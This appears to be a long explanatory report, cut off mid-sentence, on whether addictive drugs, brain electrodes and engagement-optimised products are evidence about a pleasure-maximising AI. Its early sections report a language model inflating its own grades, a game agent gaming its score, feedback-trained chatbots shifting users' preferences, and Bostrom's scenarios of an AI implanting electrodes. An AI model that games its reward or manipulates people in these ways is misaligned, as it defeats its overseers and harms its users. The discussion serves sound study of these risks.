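# Addictive Technology and Drugs as Evidence About Pleasure-Maximising AI

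## What wireheading is and why present-day cases are compared with it

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of a brain's reward system, the circuits that make an animal seek food, sex and other things useful to it, without the activities that normally trigger them. A wirehead gets pleasure from an electric current rather than from activities such as eating a good meal or spending an evening with friends. Very few people have ever had electrodes that worked in this way, but writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite addictive drugs, gambling machines, social media feeds and chatbots trained on their users' approval as small-scale, real examples of wireheading. They treat these examples as a warning about a pleasure-maximising AI, a hypothetical powerful AI whose goal is to make total human pleasure as large as possible.

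Whether the warning follows depends on what happened to the people in each case. People may feel driven to seek something they do not much enjoy, or they may enjoy themselves thoroughly but have nothing else in their lives. These two failures are easy to confuse. Today's products mostly provide evidence of the first, whereas a machine that really did maximise pleasure would risk causing the second.

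### The word and its two senses

The word "wireheading" comes from "wirehead", which Larry Niven coined in his 1969 science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy". In the story, a detective's friend is found dead in a locked apartment, apparently starved, with a device plugged into his head that fed current to the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven had in mind 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever.

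Fears about wireheading predate the term. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies — and experts are worried* (2021), by Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan, gives an example from the 1930s, when the novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined skullcaps that produced ecstasy by stimulating the brain. In Herbert W. Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage* (1963), intelligent machines built to maximise human happiness remove people's organs one by one, since organs can hurt, until only pleasure centres remain. Sandberg and Moynihan caution that an idea that recurs this persistently may be a preconception that people bring to the evidence.

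AI researchers later gave the word a different meaning. Many AI systems learn by trial and error to raise a numerical score, called the reward. Such a system wireheads when it raises the score by tampering with the measurement instead of doing the task. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) produced this effect on a small scale by letting language models grade their own work. When its own grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B rated its news summaries about 0.95 out of 1, while an outside measure put their accuracy near 0.05. When the reward came from outside grading, the same model's accuracy reached about 0.20. Other writers use the word more loosely. Sandberg and Moynihan apply it to a program that learned to steer a boat in endless circles in a racing game, picking up bonus items and never finishing the course, although the program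 did not tamper with the scoring.

The AI and human senses of wireheading overlap when people supply the AI's reward. An AI that learns from human feedback can raise its score by influencing the people who give the feedback. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) points out that the wireheading then happens in the user rather than the machine. In that paper, the word means a change in what someone prefers. This is why the cases include chatbots trained to win approval. Otherwise only the human sense matters here, so from this point on "wireheading" means something done to people.

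### Proxies, wanting and liking

A company can record clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, which the industry calls engagement, but it cannot see whether using its app benefited a customer. Engagement is a proxy for that benefit, meaning a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing that matters. A proxy can track its target fairly well until someone optimises it heavily.

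The builders of a pleasure-maximising AI would face the same difficulty. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a programmer who wants to give an AI human happiness as its final goal and so has to find a mathematical function that represents happiness. Unless the designers could measure pleasure itself, their AI would also be maximising a proxy.

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting a reward from liking it. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the motivational pull toward a reward, and it can be strong without any enjoyment. Liking is the pleasure a person feels while having the reward. The essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects laboratory findings in which changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, affect wanting but not liking. Chocolate milk tastes just as pleasant to patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine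 neurons. Drugs that block dopamine suppress the wanting of amphetamine and cocaine, but the pleasure persists. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food and resist distractions better, but they do not like the food more. These findings count against dopamine's popular reputation as the pleasure chemical.

In this report, addiction means continuing to use something despite harm and despite wishing to stop. This is a working definition, not a clinical one. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, by Alexey Turchin and a coauthor, uses the term more broadly, counting devotion to sport or a career among addictions and treating some addictions as beneficial. Under the working definition, though, a mountaineer who accepts frostbite and has no wish to stop climbing is not addicted. Turchin quotes a clear case of addiction from a 1986 medical report, in which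 a woman with an implanted brain stimulator at times begged her family to limit her access to it, and each time demanded it back.

How badly off such a person is also depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer. Hedonists about welfare hold that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want or, in many versions, what they would want if they were well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Joyless compulsion looks bad on all three views. Philosophers disagree about empty bliss, because hedonists have no objection to it. The standard test of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience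 machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user would like.

### The argument from analogy

The comparison between today's products and a future AI has spread well beyond philosophy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025) called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI", arguing that their algorithms exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. Altman runs OpenAI, which launched a video app, Sora, three months later. The launch post expressed concern about everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning, the training by reward described above). At the rival company Anthropic, Askell and Carlsmith warn in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's AI should behave, that media built for engagement can fail to serve users' long-term interests. They want Claude to be engaging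 only in the way a trusted friend is. Both companies sell products that could face the same criticism, and neither passage offers data.

Spelled out, the argument that such remarks rely on has four steps.

1. The makers of drugs, gambling machines, feeds and chatbots optimise them for short-term reward.
2. These products harm the people who use them.
3. A powerful AI that maximised pleasure would do the same thing with far more power.
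4. Therefore it would harm people more.

The early statements that people usually cite for this argument each supply only a part of it.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that market competition drives firms to make their products more addictive. Yudkowsky described such products as superstimuli, artificial objects that trigger an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. A candy bar, for example, holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors met. The idea comes from biology, where Nikolaas Tinbergen found, as Sandberg and Moynihan recount, that birds preferred oversized, extra-spotty fake eggs and neglected their own offspring. Yudkowsky extended it to video games, citing at least three players who had died after days online without rest, while acknowledging that such deaths were still exceptional.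 In Yudkowsky's illustration, a firm whose game is 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. Players who lose their jobs stop paying their subscriptions, but Yudkowsky doubted that this would restrain firms while each could still gain by making its game more addictive than its rivals' games.

A few years later, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked what would happen if a vastly capable machine maximised exactly what a familiar moral theory values. One such theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to a commentary from Santa Clara University, their machine might pursue this goal by connecting everyone to equipment that endlessly administers chemical or neurological experiences.

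Bostrom calls this kind of outcome perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant part of his 2014 book, explains that the AI does what people ask, but the easiest way to satisfy the request turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives Bostrom's examples, in which he progressively tightens the goal. An AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into a grin. If the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls the muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes into people's pleasure centres and leaves them on a permanent "bliss loop".

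A further passage from the book, which circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can pursue this goal only in the intended ways, so it gives helpful answers and makes money, and the sponsor grows more satisfied with each improvement. Once it can implant electrodes, it does that instead. This is a problem for arguments by analogy from present products, because if behaviour can change completely when a system becomes strong enough, the record of weak systems, good or bad, is a poor guide to strong ones. The scenario also leaves the sponsor blissful and does not rely on evidence about addicts.

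Turchin and the coauthor come closest to treating addiction as evidence about the future, though they worry about stimulation technology in general, with AI as only one possible source. They list alcohol, opiates, games and social networks as ways of hacking the brain's reward function, and argue that such methods are multiplying and getting cheaper. They fear that some may soon spread as pure knowledge, such as a recipe for drug-producing yeast, which no government could intercept at a border. They think the technology is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, but that lower fertility, overdoses and self-neglect could contribute to a collapse of civilisation, which might eventually lead to extinction. They also acknowledge that societies have generally coped with dangerous addictions, because these spread slowly or affect only a small part of the population.

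More recent writing combines the parts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) moves from rats and monkeys that chose brain stimulation over survival needs to an AI told to "maximize human happiness", which might flood human brains with dopamine. But the findings on wanting and liking suggest that a flood of dopamine would produce craving, not pleasure, so an AI that chose this method would fail at its own goal. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) starts with the same rat experiments and counts both addictive drugs and electrodes as wireheading, but concludes that something might corrupt an AI's own goals as drugs corrupt a mammal's motivation. That is a worry about wireheading in the AI sense, and it has no bearing on whether an AI with pleasure as its goal would harm anyone.

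The weak point of the four steps is the word "reward", which means engagement for a feed but pleasure for the imagined AI. If feeds harm people because engagement has drifted away from enjoyment, then a machine that maximised enjoyment would not have that fault, and "the same thing" in the third step is false. Defenders of the analogy can answer that anyone who optimises one narrow quantity hard enough, whether engagement or pleasure, sacrifices whatever that quantity leaves out. This is a better argument, but supporting it requires cases in which people got the pleasure and lost the rest, which a count of users who cannot stop scrolling does not provide.

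### Five questions for each case

Sorting the cases takes the same five questions each time.

1. What quantity did someone optimise? Money staked, minutes watched and approving ratings are all different from pleasure, and they differ from one another.
2. Who or what did the optimising? A chemist, a casino's design team and a learning algorithm work at very different speeds, and only some of them can fit the product to a single person.
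3. What happened to wanting and liking? The answer tells joyless compulsion from empty bliss, and a record of heavy use cannot give it, since both look alike from outside.
4. What share of people did the product capture? Turchin and the coauthor observe that millions play computer games and only a few come to harm, whereas an AI that set out to maximise total pleasure would have reason to reach everybody.
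5. Who could stop it? The woman with the stimulator had a family who could take the device away. Against an AI with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to intervene would fail.

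## Electrodes in the brain's reward system

The experiments behind Niven's story began as an attempt to repeat a result from Yale, where researchers had found a region of the cat brain in which an electric current made the animal avoid whatever it had just been doing. James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, looked for the same effect in rats, but their electrodes did not always land where they intended. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes a rat in an open enclosure that kept returning to the place where Olds had last given it a quarter-second pulse.

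Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. Each press delivered only a brief pulse, yet some rats pressed more than 1,000 times an hour, according to *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge. When the experimenters cut the current, the rats tried the lever a few more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner cautiously described the system they had found by its effect on what rats do, saying its "peculiar function is to produce a rewarding effect on behavior". Two years later, Olds went further in an article called "Pleasure Centers in the Brain", writing that a hungry rat often ignored food "in favor of the pleasure of stimulating itself electrically".

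*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews later work, which produced the most extreme figures. The rats now had a pedal. Without current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal sent current to an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control eating, rates of around 5,000 an hour were common. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

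The familiar picture of an animal that presses until it drops is accurate for electrodes in the hypothalamus but misleading for those elsewhere. Olds placed 76 electrodes throughout the brain as a rough random sample. Of these, 36 made the rats seek more stimulation, 11 made them avoid it and the rest had no effect on motivation. Rats with electrodes further forward than the hypothalamus became satiated. One pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

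Olds considered whether the rats were merely stuck in a mechanical compulsion, but he had good reason to reject the idea, because rats would also learn a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run each day, before they had received any current that day, was faster than the first run of the day before. It took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth, so the rats were clearly seeking something. Olds also noticed that the electrodes with extremely high pressing rates were usually the ones that made rats eat more, so the animals seemed to be working to make themselves hungrier. This is easier to explain if the current produced desire than if it felt like a good meal. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, point out that Olds's final publication, in 1977, described the question of a common element such as pleasure as unanswered.

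### Patient B-19

Rats cannot report how a current feels, so accounts of the feeling depend heavily on one human patient. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, had been implanting electrodes in patients since 1950, most of them from the back wards of the state mental hospital. In 1970 he operated on a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had epilepsy, suicidal depression and a history of drug abuse. Heath placed one electrode in the septal area, close to the sites that Olds and Milner had used in rats. He let B-19 stimulate himself for limited periods by pressing buttons on a device.

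Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes the counts from one of Heath's 1972 papers. In three sessions of three hours each, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested each time someone took the device away. The highest count is about 500 an hour, a tenth of the rate that Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus commonly reached.

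Heath wrote that the patient, B-19, reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) goes further, claiming "subjectively reported and behaviorally observed states of pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence, and sexual motivation". Both descriptions are the doctors' summaries. Berridge and Kringelbach looked for B-19's own words and found no quotation in which he calls the stimulation pleasurable, not even an "Oh -- that feels nice!" The stimulation made him want more of it and also made him want sex more, but it never replaced sex for him.

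They add that nobody described B-19 as showing behavioural signs of pleasure. This overstates their case, because Moan and Heath did claim "behaviorally observed" pleasure. Popular accounts overstate it further. BBC's *The science of addiction* concludes that B-19 probably "genuinely took no pleasure" in the feelings, whereas Berridge and Kringelbach say only that it is not clear he ever felt strong pleasure. The safest reading is that his psychiatrist said he reported pleasure but left no quotation from him to check this against.

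Heath had already seen that frequent pressing is weak evidence of pleasure. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 article about two earlier patients, he reported that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

The experiment was also an abuse. Heath wanted to change B-19's sexual orientation, at a time when the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder. B-19 agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana, so it is doubtful how free his consent was. Heath showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a woman $50 to have sex with him in a curtained room while equipment next door recorded his brain waves. Heath then announced that B-19 had remained heterosexual, a claim that a later review of his work has questioned. The neuropsychologist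 Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data".

These facts affect the evidence as well as Heath's reputation, because neither Heath nor B-19 was a disinterested witness to how the current felt. The treatment used the current's supposed pleasure to create new sexual responses, so Heath needed it to be pleasant. B-19 was a prisoner who depended on Heath.

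### Measuring liking apart from wanting

Lever presses can't show whether an animal feels pleasure, because it may press for something it wants but doesn't like. Berridge and Kringelbach use facial reactions instead. Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape or shake their heads at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice react in much the same way, so an experimenter can film a rat tasting sugar and count the licks. As a measure of pleasure should, the count changes as the animal goes from hungry to full, and when it has learned to dislike a taste.

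The licks cannot show that a rat feels anything. Berridge and Kringelbach therefore write "liking" with quotation marks for the measurable reaction and without them for conscious pleasure. They think the two usually occur together, but cite experiments in which people showed the reaction without the feeling.

In 1991, Berridge first applied the test to electrodes, working with Valenstein, Heath's critic. They tested whether hypothalamic stimulation made rats eat by making food taste better. Under stimulation, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but they did not lick their lips more often at sweet tastes. If anything, they reacted to sugar as if it were bitter, gaping and shaking their heads. The current had made the rats want food more, while their liking for it stayed the same or fell. This also partly explains the hungry rats that had puzzled Olds.

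Electrodes at these sites release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a structure at the base of the forebrain, so if dopamine produced pleasure, the electrodes probably would too. The findings on Parkinson's patients and mice are already evidence against dopamine producing pleasure. Berridge ran a harsher test on rats, using a nerve poison that left them with about 1 per cent of their normal dopamine, and their facial reactions to sweetness did not change. Kringelbach and Berridge write in Scientific American that such rats no longer seek food and will starve unless someone nurses them, yet still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths.

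Some Parkinson's patients who take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine develop compulsions to gamble, shop or take more of their medication, but they typically do not report intense pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise, who had proposed in 1980 that dopamine turns sensations into pleasure, had abandoned the idea by the mid-1990s. By 2008 he was writing that "pleasure is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations".

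One demonstration used a metal stick that gives a mild electric shock. A normal rat touches it once or twice and then keeps away. The BBC reports that when Berridge activated rats' dopamine systems, the rats became engrossed by the stick and kept returning to sniff and nuzzle it despite the shocks. They had never benefited from the stick, so the memory of past enjoyment cannot explain its appeal. A sceptic can still reply that the dopamine itself felt good and that this made the stick attractive.

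Berridge and Kringelbach accept that this kind of reply could apply to electrodes too. A current could put the animal in a pleasant state without making sugar taste any better. Facial reactions to food cannot rule that out, so they return to human patients for the last step of their argument.

### What later patients reported

Surgeons now use deep brain stimulation, a steady current through implanted electrodes, to treat Parkinson's disease, chronic pain and some psychiatric conditions. Schlaepfer, Cohen and colleagues (2008) tried it in the nucleus accumbens of people whose depression had resisted other treatment, and reported the results in *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression*. (Anhedonia is the loss of pleasure or interest.) Berridge and Kringelbach quote the team's finding that there were "no 'liking' effects during stimulation".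 Most patients could not tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went there the next day. A woman mentioned that she would like to take up bowling again, which she had loved twelve years earlier.

The two patients formed plans without any noticeable pleasure, as the theory predicts. But they are an imperfect match for B-19, who craved the current, because they could not tell whether theirs was on and so did not crave it. Their severe depression might also have muted pleasure that the current would give someone else.

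In another case, when doctors first switched on an electrode in a woman's subthalamic nucleus, a common target in treating Parkinson's disease, she declared herself in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She later went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she grew tense, suspicious and hostile, and came to believe that her sons were plotting to get her money. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that wanting has no fixed emotional tone. It can feel like eager anticipation, and it can turn into frustration or dread without weakening.

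Berridge and Kringelbach call this kind of wanting a "sham reward". An onlooker, and perhaps the patient, may mistake the eagerness for enjoyment. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a patient's silence about pleasure supports the theory, and a report of pleasure can be attributed to confusion, few reports could count against it. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves call for better studies of what people feel during stimulation.

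Many neuroscientists hold the main rival view to Berridge and Kringelbach's, and think dopamine is a teaching signal. It marks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and so strengthens whatever the animal has just done. On this account, a rat keeps pressing because each pulse reinforces the last press. Berridge and Kringelbach reply that animals seem able to learn about rewards without dopamine. The dispute matters much less for wireheading than for neuroscience, because on both accounts a rat could press all night without enjoying it.

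### Pressing through foot shocks

An electric current excites whatever cells lie near the tip of the wire. A newer method, optogenetics, is more selective. Researchers use a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into one type of nerve cell, then switch those cells on with light from an optical fibre.

Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018), in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, gave mice a metal spout that turned on the light for one second at each touch. They compared two types of accumbens cell, which differ in the dopamine receptor they carry. Mice with the light aimed at the first type (D1) averaged more than 500 touches per half-hour over nine days, during which the experimenters moved the spout twice. Mice with the light aimed at the second type (D2) also worked for it, though less hard. But in another test, where the D2 mice only had to go to a particular corner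 to get the light, they showed no preference for it, and a few gradually came to avoid the corner. Light to the same cells looked mildly rewarding in one test and neutral or worse in the other, which is a further reason not to infer pleasure from how often an animal works for a stimulus.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, tested whether mice would keep stimulating their own dopamine neurons when doing so also brought pain. The mice poked their noses into a hole to trigger light that stimulated dopamine neurons in the midbrain. After training, every third dose of light came with a half-second shock to the feet. In one group 6 of 20 mice carried on, and in another 12 of 24 did. The rest cut back sharply. A clustering program sorted the mice by comparing them with one another, so the exact shares are only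 a rough guide, but many mice clearly gave up direct dopamine stimulation to avoid a mild shock.

The persistent mice earned more of the light during training, but they did not seem to want it more. When Yang and colleagues kept raising the number of pokes required for each dose, both kinds of mouse gave up at about the same point. Both were also equally sensitive to heat pain. The difference lay partly in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in reacting to threats, which responded less to the shocks in the persistent mice. When the researchers reduced its activity, the number of mice that persisted rose from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20. When they increased it in the other group, the number fell from 12 of 24 to 7. So compulsion in these mice had as much to do with a weak response to harm as with the strength of wanting. Yang and colleagues did not measure liking, so their results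 don't show whether it is separate from wanting.

The closest human parallel is the woman who begged her family to take away her stimulator and then demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues published her case in 1986. Her electrode was in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *The Erotic Button*, an essay that appears to retell the same case, adds that she developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, stopped going out and washing, and eventually stopped eating. She called the erotic sensation "pleasant discomfort". It gave her some pleasure, but hardly enough to explain why she neglected everything else.

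### The hedonic hotspots

Berridge and Kringelbach describe a set of small sites in the brain, which they call hedonic hotspots, where the right chemical makes a rat like sweetness more. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and might be about a cubic centimetre in a human if it scales with the brain. One lies in the nucleus accumbens and fills only a tenth of it. Another is in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. A third is in the brainstem, and there may be two more in the cortex.

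Injecting an opioid, a substance that acts like morphine, into the accumbens hotspot at least doubles the licks that sugar produces. The effect depends on both the chemical and the location. Dopamine in the same spot makes rats eager to eat but adds no licks. The same opioid injection further back in the accumbens also makes rats want food, but it cuts the licks to half their normal level. Rats also come to prefer a place where they received opioids in the hotspot, which suggests that the injection is welcome even without sugar, although place preference is again a measure of approach.

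The hotspots work together. If experimenters block opioid signals in either the accumbens or the pallidal hotspot, stimulating the other one no longer increases liking. Kringelbach and Berridge suggest in Scientific American that intense euphoria is so much rarer than everyday pleasure because it seems to need the whole network at once, whereas wanting is comparatively easy to set off. Only damage to the ventral pallidum appears to abolish a rat's normal enjoyment of food. Kringelbach and Berridge know of one man who suffered such damage in a drug overdose and afterwards reported hopelessness and an inability to feel pleasure. A single patient is weak evidence, and they say it is unclear whether the human circuit works in the same way.

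Berridge and Kringelbach leave open whether electrodes can give pleasure, though they write that most published cases do not look very pleasant and that more studies would help. They have no doubt that some stimulation relieves distress. Kringelbach has seen chronic pain patients get dramatic relief when the current comes on, and he and Berridge suspect that brain stimulation improves mood partly by relieving something bad. B-19, who was suicidal when Heath operated, may have pressed his button for the same reason. A simple choice between wanting and liking leaves out the possibility that a person presses to escape misery, rather than for bliss or out of a pointless craving.

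One of their own patients is harder to fit into the sceptical account. He had lost a limb and felt pain where it had been. Stimulating his brainstem stopped the pain and, they report, brought on deep feelings of pleasure. Scans showed a burst of activity in a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, that closely tracks how pleasant people find things. It is active when people first sip chocolate milk and goes quiet once they have had enough. The relief of pain may account for some of what he felt, but he is still a better candidate for a happy wirehead than B-19.

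### Scott Alexander's question and the reply to it

The blogger Scott Alexander brought this research to readers interested in AI and ethics in a 2010 post called "Are Wireheads Happy?" Alexander grants that wireheads look happy, since they fight to keep the current on. But people often want things they don't especially enjoy. Eating one Pringle, for example, greatly increases the urge to eat a second without making Pringles taste any better. People can also enjoy something without feeling much urge to do it. Alexander loved every minute of writing a novel but could not get past the second chapter. If electrodes act on wanting, someone who chooses to have them implanted may end up desperate to keep the current running but no happier.

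More broadly, Alexander criticises the habit, common in economics, of inferring what people value from what they choose. Someone who works late to buy a phone and neglects their family may enjoy the family more but feel a stronger pull towards the phone. In that case their choices do not reveal what would make them happy, and a helper who relied only on those choices would serve them badly. The argument could hold even if some details of the neuroscience were wrong, because it requires only that wanting and liking can differ in ordinary life. The evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence about what B-19 felt.

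The post has an obvious gap as a case against wireheading, though, which Jeff Kaufman identified in a footnote to *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012). Even if past experiments stimulated desire, Kaufman writes, it is "not a stretch" to assume that we can work out what we are stimulating and "go for pleasure", or for both together. Alexander had already partly conceded this when he remarked that a policy of promoting liking alone might differ from wireheading only in where the probe is placed.

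The hotspots give Kaufman's reply some support, because they show that some interventions in the brain do increase liking. They also show why a better-placed wire might not be enough. An ordinary electrode excites whatever is near its tip, while the effect in rats depends on a particular chemical signal in a very small place, along with activity in other hotspots. Light may work better than current. In early experiments, exciting neurons in the pallidal hotspot with a laser doubled rats' liking for sweetness, as measured by how often they licked their lips. That is still far from the intense, unfading pleasure Kaufman imagines, perhaps as a kind of retirement for people who have saved up for it.

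These are engineering obstacles, and a pleasure-maximising AI would have strong reason to work on them. Kaufman points out that if someone overcomes them and happiness is all that matters, consent to the operation would hardly matter, and forcing it on those who refuse might even be a duty. Kaufman finds that conclusion repellent but sees no real reason to count pleasure from a wire as worth less than any other kind.

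## Addictive drugs

Drugs act on the brain's reward system without surgery, and many millions of people have tried them. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, while nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. Heroin is also an opioid, and opioids make rats like sugar more when they reach a hedonic hotspot. Some drugs therefore give real pleasure as well as a strong urge to take more, so they are a better test than most electrodes of what happens when people can have pleasure on demand.

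Nobody designed addictive drugs to maximise pleasure. Bayer launched heroin in 1898 as a cough medicine, and a modern dealer profits from repeat sales whether or not the customer enjoys the drug.

*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) sorts mathematical models of addiction into three families. In homeostatic models, drugs shift the body's set points until the user needs the drug to reach them. In reinforcement-learning models, drugs corrupt the process by which the brain learns what is worth pursuing. Economic models treat a drug as a good whose use changes how much the user later values it. The families differ in what they imply about how pleasure changes with continued use and whether addicts' choices show what is good for them.

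### Tolerance and the opponent process

Tolerance is the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated exposure. In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974), the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit explained it with a general theory of emotion, which they applied to opiates, parachuting and love. A drug first produces a pleasant reaction, the a-process. The brain then produces an unpleasant b-process, which pulls the person's mood back towards neutral. The b-process starts late and outlasts the drug. With repeated use, it grows stronger and longer, while the a-process stays the same.

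At any moment, a drug user feels the pleasure from the drug minus the opposing reaction to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first dose produces 10 units of pleasure and an opposing reaction of 2. The user feels a high of 8, then a low of 2 once the drug has worn off. If months of use raise the opposing reaction to 9, the same dose gives a high of 1 and a low of 9. By then the user is mostly taking the drug to escape the low.

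George Koob and Michel Le Moal explained this in terms of brain chemistry, attributing the a-process to dopamine and opioids, and the b-process chiefly to a stress chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor. They also argued that the set point drifts downward, so a heavy user no longer returns to normal between doses. Koob and other colleagues tested this in 2002 with a version of Olds's method, measuring the weakest current for which rats would work. Rats that could take cocaine for six hours a day needed more and more current, while rats with one hour a day did not. Koob's team interpreted this as a loss of pleasure, though working for a current measures wanting.

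The main objection to the theory is that people relapse when they have no withdrawal to escape. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that many people complete detoxification and start again months or years later. Withdrawal from cocaine is fairly mild, and one study of users found no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days of abstinence. Even the stress chemical is an uncertain sign of distress, because rats seek out stimulation of the cells that release it. Robinson and Berridge accept that many addicts take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other misery, but they doubt that this is the underlying cause of addiction, because if it were, relieving the distress would end the addiction.

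### Incentive sensitisation

Some effects of drugs grow stronger with repeated use. In the 1980s researchers found that animals given amphetamine or cocaine at intervals became more agitated with each dose, and that their brains released more dopamine. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge built their theory of addiction on this finding in 1993. They proposed that repeated use makes a susceptible person's dopamine system more reactive for months or years. The work on electrodes and facial reactions indicates that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, so the person wants the drug more and more without enjoying it any more.

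The extra wanting comes in bursts, usually when something reminds the person of the drug. Cabin crew who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they know they cannot smoke, but start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Tolerance can hide the sensitisation for a few weeks after someone stops taking a drug. As tolerance fades, the sensitised response reappears, which may be why craving is often stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days.

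Robinson and Berridge think there is little evidence that addicts usually come to like their drug less, although popular accounts describe them as chasing a high that has disappeared. They accept some of the blame for this misunderstanding, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking falling. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, but their liking for it "remained high and stable". Rising doses do not prove that pleasure has faded, since a user who has grown tolerant of a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects can take more.

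Describing many addicts as joylessly compelled is therefore too bleak, because they may enjoy the drug as much as they ever did and still pursue it far more than that enjoyment would justify.

A few cases come close to wanting a drug without liking it at all. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users did much the same for a tiny dose of morphine. These experiments show that a drug can influence behaviour without giving any pleasure the user can notice, though people outside a laboratory rarely take doses so small.

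Heroin is the hardest case for the incentive-sensitisation theory. In a study of people addicted to heroin, an injection produced a euphoric high but no measurable release of dopamine. This supports the separation of pleasure from dopamine, but it also counts against the view that dopamine drives the craving for heroin. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that brain scans are insensitive, since dopamine may have to rise fivefold to change the reading by a tenth. The participants had also taken methadone, a long-acting opioid, only a day earlier, when tolerance would mask any sensitisation. Other teams did detect dopamine release after morphine and after remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, in people who were not dependent on opioids. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human evidence is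 limited and somewhat contradictory, so their theory is better supported for cocaine and amphetamine than for heroin.

### Redish's learning model

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, showed how a drug's pull could outgrow its reward even if the drug never became more rewarding and the brain never became more sensitive to it. The neuroscientist A. David Redish began with a standard account of learning, in which an animal keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation leads to. After each experience it corrects the estimate by a fraction of its mistake. Leaving out delays and longer chains of events, the rule is:

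error = reward − current value

new value = current value + learning rate × error

With a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the first error is 1, so the value rises to 0.1. The second error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. As the value approaches 1, the error approaches zero and learning stops. On the teaching-signal view, brief bursts of dopamine carry this error, so dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward and stop responding once the animal has learned to expect it.

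Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the user predicts its effects. Redish represented this with an extra term, D, which the brain cannot cancel by learning to expect the drug:

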